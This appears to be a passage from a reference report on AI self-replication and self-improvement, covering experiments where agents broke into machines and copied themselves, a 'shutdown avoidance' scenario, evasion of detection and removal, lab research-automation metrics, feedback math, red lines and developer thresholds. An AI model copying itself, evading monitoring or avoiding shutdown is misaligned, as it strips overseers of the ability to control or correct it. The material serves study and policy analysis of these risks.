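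Chance matters while there are few copies. Even if b is larger than d, a line started by one copy dies out with probability d/b. For the three-day replicator with quarantine, this probability is 0.18/0.23, or about 78 percent. The chance that the lines from ten independent copies all die out is only about 8 percent, so stopping the first few copies is much easier than stopping an established population.

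The formula doesn't account for growth slowing as the replicator runs out of devices it can infect. If each copy needs 15 TV boxes, as Gemma did, even a network as large as Kimwolf could hold only about 133,000 copies, each of them very slow. However, an AI replicator might adapt to the clean-up or infect the same devices again, so Mirai's removal rates may overstate how quickly it would be removed.

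An agent that usually fails to copy itself may still spread quickly. If it tried once an hour and succeeded 6 percent of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did at the third machine, it would make about 1.4 copies a day. On the real internet, it would first have to find machines with both a suitable flaw and a powerful processor, and that search would probably limit its growth more than failed attempts would. *Tiny Enough to Break In* argues that its success rate of one in ten would be poor for a paid human intruder but may be enough for a program that can try thousands of machines at almost no cost.

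In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced a threat model called rogue replication, which treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. In the formula, acquiring resources raises b and evading shutdown lowers d. An agent that can do only one may still fail to spread. If it copies itself quickly but stays visible, defenders can remove the copies, and if it hides well but can't get more hardware, its population stays small.

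The agent could rent hardware instead of stealing it. A processor like the one in Hintze's study rents for about $50 to $100 a day, so a copy that earned more than this could cover its own rent and save for the next copy. This requires a steady income and suppliers that accept the agent as a customer. *RepliBench* tested parts of both in 2025, and the identity check was the clearest obstacle. Palisade's agents broke into machines, so they didn't need money, but they did need badly protected machines with expensive processors, which are presumably much rarer than badly protected TV boxes.

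### Would anyone notice?

Critics of the Palisade study doubt that such agents could get far in a well-run company network. Watkins notes that a full language model is much harder to move than a small worm, and Live Science reports a concern that transferring hundreds of gigabytes would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing security by attacking it, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome look far less frightening.

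File size is a serious obstacle to copying the largest models. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, 5 trillion weights take up 10 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. At the same speed, Qwen3.6-27B, the 54-gigabyte model that completed Palisade's chain across four countries, would take about seven minutes. Some agents in the study also downloaded public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so defenders can't rely on seeing a large transfer between infected machines.

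The objection about monitoring is harder to answer, because Palisade's targets were unmonitored. A company that watches its processors might notice a model server even if it missed the transfer, since the server uses a lot of memory and power. But few people monitor the traffic of a household device such as a television box, and a slow model running on one may cause no noticeable fault.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns that the world is "rapidly approaching" a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. The tests support his concern about the direction of progress, but no experiment has measured how long copies survive when someone tries to remove them. Meanwhile, internet providers can quarantine infected homes, and manufacturers can ship household devices without default passwords, as rules for the British market already require.

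## Can AI systems build better successors?

A model that copies itself from machine to machine only produces more copies of the same model. Building a better one requires the work that AI companies spend months on: deciding what to try, testing it, gathering data, training the model and checking whether it improved. The result is a different system, so building a successor is not self-replication. But Good's argument depends on the ability to build successors, and two of the companies that build the most capable models now publish measurements of how much of this work their own systems do.

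### The work behind a new model

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a classification from Epoch AI to divide research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into these phases and found that output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. Anthropic describes a similar pattern, in which Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lags far behind them in choosing goals.

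| Part of the work | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Very little | Set priorities and decide which results to pursue |
| Ideas | Proposes experiments on a given problem | Choose the problem and the measure of success |
| Code | Writes most of it | Direct and review it |
| Experiments | Runs them for hours or days, and repairs what breaks | Provide access, a budget and a deadline |
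| Data | Writes exercises that software can check | Obtain other data and design the checks |
| Evaluation | Runs tests and drafts reviews | Decide which results to trust and whether to release the model |
| Compute | Makes some chips and programs more efficient | Pay for it and allocate it |

### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic's regular speed-up test, in which Claude went from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up within a year, concerns the experiments row. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same code is sounder, and it shows that Claude has become much better at improving a metric that someone else has chosen.

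In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents had more freedom and designed every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 (the weak supervisor's own performance) to 100 percent (the strong model's performance after training on correct answers). Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent using roughly $18,000 of computing and 800 cumulative hours, about ten times what two people would work in a full-time week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

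To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. The best model's suggestion won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten, a model with these scores would have the better idea at about 24 percent of all decisions (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20).

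Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90 percent. Anthropic found no work at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require a system to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

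Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings, so outsiders can't check them. The share of work Claude does also isn't a direct measure of how much faster research goes. If the index measured working time, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

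OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own classification, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

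By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If an agent workday produced as much as a human one, the organisation would be getting about four times as much work done as it would without agents. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many bottlenecks.

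Estimates of how much AI speeds up research overall are the most relevant evidence but the least reliable. When Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's next risk report was more cautious about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it concluded that research had become significantly faster but was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

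### Research without an answer key

Nearly all these measurements concern tasks with a clear goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without one. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables have drifted from the data it had before. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the original researchers later graded its answer as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

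Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw framework. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the internet. The organisers fixed one bug in the framework, but the agents did all the other engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the organisers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

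The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started from sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

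The agents also failed to use the good criticism they received. Another agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its objections overlapped with those of the human graders, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could serve as a verifier for reinforcement learning, which might bring rapid progress in research skill. They can't tell whether theirs is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

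Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result describes AI as of mid-2026. It also doesn't show how much progress in AI depends on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can't yet write a good paper may already do much of the work that advances the field. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle it.

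### Feedback strength

Suppose AI systems do speed up AI research. Whether the process then feeds itself depends on how much further progress each piece of progress causes. Call this number m. One unit of progress leads to m further units, which lead to m² more, and so on:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is less than one

This is the same sum as for the parts of the lunar factory. At m = 0.3, one unit grows to 1/0.7, or about 1.43 units. At m = 0.8, it grows to 1/0.2, or 5. In both cases the gains shrink toward zero, and people have to supply another unit from outside, for example by hiring researchers or buying chips.

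When m = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the sum has no limit and a single push keeps progress going at a steady rate. When m is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

| m | Total after 5 further rounds | After 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 64 | No limit |

After five rounds, an observer could easily mistake an m of 0.8 for 1, or 1 for 1.1, so anyone relying only on measured progress may notice the difference late. The value of m can also change. It falls if improvements become harder to find, and rises if better models take over more of the research.

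The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round lasts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of the work separately from the delay before an improvement speeds up research. At m = 1.1, the amount added per round doubles in a little over seven rounds. This takes about 22 months if each round lasts three months, and about seven months if each lasts one.

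### An estimate of m

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers and amount of compute. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. They also distinguish it from automation, since a laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow if new ideas became hard enough to find.

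Their model follows an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms reach a given ability with less computing, so the same training run produces a more capable model. That model makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three numbers, and this product plays the part of m:

m = a × b × c

- a is the return to research. It measures by how many percent algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
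- b is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.
- c describes how the index responds to efficiency. The estimate of about 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

For m to exceed one, b must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues test this using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies hadn't established any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

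In the series, a gain of 9 percent per point gives m = 6.5 × (ln 4)/16, or about 0.56, so each unit of outside progress leads to 2.3 units in total. If the true gain over the 16 points was only twofold, m is 0.28 and the total is 1.4 units. For m to reach 1, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

This margin depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, a becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the fourfold gain gives m = 1.18, above the threshold, while the twofold gain gives 0.59. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would lower a. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown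 100-fold in six months.

An average can also hide a recent change. If the first 10 of the 16 points raised productivity by a third and the last six tripled it, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent gain would be 20 percent per point, enough to cross the threshold. This example is invented, and no published data show how the gain was spread over the 16 points.

The paper contains another way to estimate b, which points in the other direction. A developer can get more work from AI by running better models or by running more copies. Estimates from 2023 imply that a one-point gain on the index adds as much work as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the value of more copies depends on the share of the budget that goes to running them. With a still at 1, b can reach 0.15 under the 35 percent estimate only if the company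 spends at least half of its research budget on running AI systems, and under the 16 percent estimate even the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. No developer has published this share. Both methods use weak data, one from a staff survey and the other from old measurements, so "not yet" is a best guess with wide uncertainty in both directions.

Even a value above one might not last. If AI systems speed up only some parts of training, the remaining parts limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Some parts can also be sped up only so far. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI begins to help with the next obstacle.

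### Is compute the limit?

An agent can write many experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs processors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments and other development runs took the rest. If AI makes researchers faster but the company doesn't add chips, experiments will wait longer to run.

OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that compute is already scarce. In August the company restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of processors assigned to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI found that training for other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

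A subtler obstacle is that some algorithms help only at large scale. In the simplest model, a system's capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T. With T = 100 and A = 100, both formulas give 10,000. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000, the first gives 100,000, while the second stays at 10,000 until the company builds a larger computer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs, though the effect is less extreme than in the second formula.

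One good reply is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Another is that efficiency frees compute. If a new method needs a third of the processing for the same result, the company can run three times as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. The second reply fails if useful experiments must grow along with the newest models, and it's unclear whether they must. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

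Another reply is that a more capable model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help make the next model more capable. This second loop adds to the first, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But the loop depends on factories, power grids and planning offices, which AI research can't speed up much for now. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

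Data could also become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the researcher Beren Millidge the view that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering out bad text gives a one-time gain. Developers can more easily keep producing training exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may learn to design them, at least where a verifier exists.

### Has the acceleration begun?

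Anthropic gives the most detailed case for expecting AI systems to build better successors soon. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people can do that small part of the work while Claude does the rest, which implies "compounding acceleration". Anthropic also doesn't assume that people will remain better at judgement, because scores on its next-step test have risen. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for government regulation and for the industry to support a broader slowdown.

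If a team becomes four times as productive and stays there, it moves faster, but at a steady speed. For the gains to compound, each new model has to make the team more productive again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Anthropic has already met one obstacle to this, as human review became the new bottleneck when Claude produced more code.

The company also points out that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Developers' staff, chips and spending also grew quickly over the same period, and any of these could have caused the acceleration without feedback from AI. OpenAI's figures also leave the cause uncertain. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

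A sceptic can therefore accept all the developers' numbers and still deny that they show a self-sustaining process. Agents do more of the work, but people still choose what that work is, and the one measure that bears directly on speed shows less than a doubling. Many people who are alarmed accept this description of the present, and Chan, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors agree that the gains are still too small for an explosion. They and the sceptics disagree mostly about how long that will remain true.

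Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without tripling the growth rate if a shortage of compute limited its progress.

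Acceleration might also be limited to certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, it is more likely in tasks that software can check, such as programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms, than in work that depends on judgement. A system could then become very good at making training cheaper while its successors still abandoned promising ideas after five hours. Progress in checkable tasks could also lead to progress in other work, for example if the system discovered a method that let models learn from much less data.

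Waiting for full automation would be a mistake. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The series supports this criticism, since at m = 0.8 every improvement people contribute becomes five times as large. A company in that position could pull far ahead of its competitors and of the people who check its models, even though its researchers still chose the problems and progress would fade without them.

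## Which milestones to watch, and how to tell when one is passed

A fully automated laboratory would be a late warning, because AI could greatly speed up research before then. Scientists, European regulators and AI developers have named earlier events to watch for, but their definitions differ, and some describe events that have already happened.

### From a principle to a red line

One of the first attempts to define a milestone came from a conference at Asilomar in California. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

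The principle calls for controls but doesn't ban anything. It covers only systems designed for the purpose, so it doesn't apply to a general agent that happens to be able to copy itself. It also doesn't predict, as Pan and colleagues suggested, that the two abilities would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity.

A stricter rule followed in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that they compared the cooperation they wanted to Cold War efforts to avert nuclear war. The first of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies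 and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The line limits what a system is able to do, so a successful test crosses it even if the system never spreads. It also requires humans to both approve and assist. The Fudan researchers approved the copying but left the agents to carry it out, so on a literal reading two models crossed the line in December 2024, nine months after the scientists drew it. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably crossed the other half, on self-improvement, in 2025 by rewriting its own harness. The line covers both a copy on a laboratory computer and a population of copies that nobody can remove, but a government would be unlikely to respond to both in the same way.

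The scientists expected this difficulty. Their statement calls for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there is a meaningful risk of crossing them, and puts the burden of proof on developers. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have developers show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

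The penalty is also hard to apply. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes an earlier dialogue, which recommended that any system that crosses a red line be shut down immediately, "including all copies". A developer can do this only if it knows where the copies are, and the red line on replication exists to prevent a system from spreading to machines its developer can't find.

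### What European law says

*Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act lists, among the risks that international approaches have identified, those from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". A recital helps to interpret a law but imposes no duties. Those are in the Act's articles, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way for developers of the most capable models to meet them.

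The code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" as a possible source of serious risk. It lists the ability to automate AI research separately. Both can contribute to loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But the code sets no level at which either ability becomes unacceptable. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached.

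The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says a developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. These deadlines suit a single theft of weights better than a growing number of copies. If copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, their number would roughly triple before the first report was due and grow about 650-fold in the four weeks allowed between updates.

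The definition of exfiltration also has a gap. It requires someone, or the model itself, to access or transfer weights "from their secure storage". Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so it did not meet this definition when it copied itself through four countries, although the break-ins would count as cyberattacks outside an experiment.

Small replicators may also escape these rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token. For Qwen2.5-72B, which replicated in nine of the ten Fudan trials, this gives

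6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴

which is below the limit. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, but somebody first has to notice the danger. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, which makes sense for abilities that appear first in the largest models. Replication needs a model that is good enough and small enough to move.

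The code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2026.

### How the developers' thresholds changed

Developers' own policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in late 2023, covered replication and research in one category, model autonomy. A model reached the highest level, "critical", if it could support itself and replicate on the open internet, get past the company's security to steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at this level despite safeguards.

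The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separated the two abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Autonomous replication became a Research Category. Unlike Tracked Categories, Research Categories have no thresholds, and they cover risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't yet measure well.

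Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company could therefore reach Critical at a steady fivefold speed, without each generation arriving faster than the last. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under this version of the framework, were below High in all three Tracked Categories.

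Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed this threshold but kept two for AI research. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). In that version, a model reaches the first research threshold when people have used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

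Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that showed early signs of being able to survive and spread by itself. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, which prompts more testing without automatically requiring the safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research. Version 3.0, from February 2026, reorganised the policy around four categories of risk, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development.

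### Did the companies drop replication?

Live in the Future, an online publication, claims that Anthropic "dropped autonomous self-replication from ASL-3 capability thresholds entirely" in February 2026, and that OpenAI similarly made self-replication a research topic. It compares these changes with rising test scores and calls the pattern "unmistakable".

The policies partly support this, since replication by itself no longer triggers safeguards at either company or at DeepMind. But the dates are wrong. Anthropic gave up the threshold 16 months before its new policy in February, and OpenAI made its change ten months before that policy, so OpenAI wasn't following Anthropic's February decision. The dates also weaken the suspicion about motives, because Anthropic introduced its checkpoint two months before the first Fudan study reported that any model had copied itself.

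Anthropic still examines the danger. Its February report lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight ways that sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe. The company rated the overall risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". But it no longer states a level of replication ability that would oblige it to act.

Live in the Future's other, more serious complaint is that in the same month Anthropic withdrew its commitment to halt development if its safety measures fell behind, and replaced it with a more flexible roadmap. A threshold binds a company only if crossing it has consequences, so this change weakened every threshold in the policy, including the one for AI research. Chris Painter, who had reviewed the policy from outside the company, warned that society is unprepared for the risks.

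OpenAI defends its choice with a general rule. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. On this view, the harm comes from what the copies do rather than from the copying, and the categories for weapons and hacking already cover much of that harm. A model that breaks into computers to replicate might well reach the cybersecurity threshold first.

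Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it isn't enough for a company to defend against moves it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is an autonomous system. Another argument for his position is that replication makes other failures harder to correct. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall copies on other people's machines, which comes close to meeting OpenAI's requirement of irreversibility.

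Experts disagreed about the new framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised it for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication, which makes sense because the earlier version treated replication as part of a broader category. In April 2025, it was reasonable to object to a threshold on the grounds that replication was hard to measure, since the first broad set of replication tests had only just appeared. That objection is weaker now that researchers have measured complete chains of copies.

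### Nine milestones

The table below distinguishes between a copy that runs once in a laboratory and copies that survive a determined search, a distinction that neither the red line nor the companies' thresholds make. The table is this reference's synthesis, and no regulator or company has adopted it. "Shown" means someone has published a record of at least one complete success, however rare.

| Milestone | Observable test | Common false positive | Status in December 2026 |
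|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction 1: runs a copy on a prepared machine | Given the files and a suitable machine, the agent starts a second copy that answers requests | A company starts more instances, or a person's script does all the copying | Shown in December 2024 |
| Reproduction 2: obtains a machine itself | The agent starts without access to a second machine, rents one or breaks in, and runs a copy of itself there | The agent installs a different model, or the quoted rate covers only the copying step | Shown in May 2026, on targets with one easy flaw |
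| Reproduction 3: the copy copies again | A grandchild runs, and nobody helped its parent | A worm spreads while the model controlling it stays where it was | Shown in May 2026, on prepared targets |
| Reproduction 4: copies persist against removal | People who know about the copies hunt for them for 30 days, and at least as many are running at the end | Copies survive because nobody is looking | Not shown |
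| Reproduction 5: copies pay for themselves | For 30 days, the copies' earnings cover their hardware, and no person lends them money or an account | The owner's credit card pays for the server or the model | Not shown, though models have rented servers in tests |
| Improvement 1: improves its harness | With the same model, the new harness beats the old one on tasks that played no part in the editing | The agent tricks the scoring code, or someone has switched to a stronger model | Shown in 2023 for a short program and in 2025 for a coding agent |
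| Improvement 2: improves its training | Two training runs differ only in the system's change, and the changed run is cheaper or gives a better model | AI speeds up a small test program, or writes most of the company's code | Shown on a small scale in 2025 |
| Improvement 3: trains a successor at least as good without human help | People supply hardware, existing data and a budget, and outside testers find the new model at least as good on hidden tasks, including model training | The system copies or slightly retrains existing weights, or a tiny model rebuilds a program it has memorised | Not shown for a useful language model |
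| Improvement 4: the successor does so faster | With the same computing power, each of several rounds takes less time than the last for an equal gain | The developer adds chips or staff, or progress is fast but steady | Not shown |

The first reproduction row is based on Pan and colleagues' study, and the next two on tests by Air and colleagues, whose longest replication chain crossed four countries. In all of these experiments, researchers told the model to replicate. The saving in Gemini's training time was only 1 percent, but it came from software that Google used in practice.

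Each list is in rough order of difficulty, but a system needn't pass the milestones in that order. For example, copies can persist without earning anything if they run on stolen hardware, and they may never have to break into any machines if they rent them legally, though a supplier can then cut them off.

Percentages often make a milestone seem passed when it hasn't been. Clark reports that the prototype worm from Toronto and Cambridge found flaws in about 80 percent of cases, exploited about 53 percent of those, and copied itself after 88 percent of the successful exploits. A headline reporting an 88 percent success rate would describe only the copying step, which used ready-made tools. The whole attack succeeded about 37 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88).

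Headlines can also be correct about an early row and misleading about a later one. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* is right about the first row, and the article points out that the models were following orders. It also describes a scenario in the Fudan study called "shutdown avoidance", in which the agent had to detect that someone was about to switch it off and copy itself before that happened. Nobody then looked for the copy, so the scenario didn't test persistence against removal.

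The fourth reproduction row matters most for control and has the weakest evidence. The Straits Times reports Anthropic's argument that replicating models would be hard to shut down because they have no central switch-off point and could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. That argument is a good reason to run the test. Researchers could do so fairly by placing copies on an isolated network, letting a security team search for them with ordinary tools, and counting the remaining copies every day. The count has to include machines that the team considers clean, because a few hidden copies could start the growth again if the team stopped after removing the ones it knew about.

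A "not shown" entry can go out of date quickly. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that the models it had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many parts of the task and were improving fast. Thirteen months later, Air and colleagues had demonstrated the milestones in the second and third rows under easy conditions.

### Why progress in one list says little about the other

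A perfect copy has the same abilities as the original. Qwen3.6-27B could have spread to a thousand machines without getting better at anything, so its chain of copies doesn't count toward any milestone in the improvement list. Conversely, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its harness, but its agents never started a copy of themselves. A company could reach the last improvement row with a model that never leaves its servers and has no access to its own weight file.

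The lists do share some skills. An agent that is good at operating servers will find it easier both to install a copy of itself and to run a training experiment. Progress on one list is therefore a reason to test the agent on the other, though it could still fail.

The most serious combination would be copies that persist against removal and can also train successors at least as good as themselves. If the copies only persisted, their weights would stay fixed, and defenders could study them for as long as they needed. A company could switch off the machines if a model trained successors only inside that company. With both abilities, the system would be beyond the company's control, and each generation could be better at avoiding removal. If the system also reached the milestone in the last row, defenders would have less time to respond to each new version.

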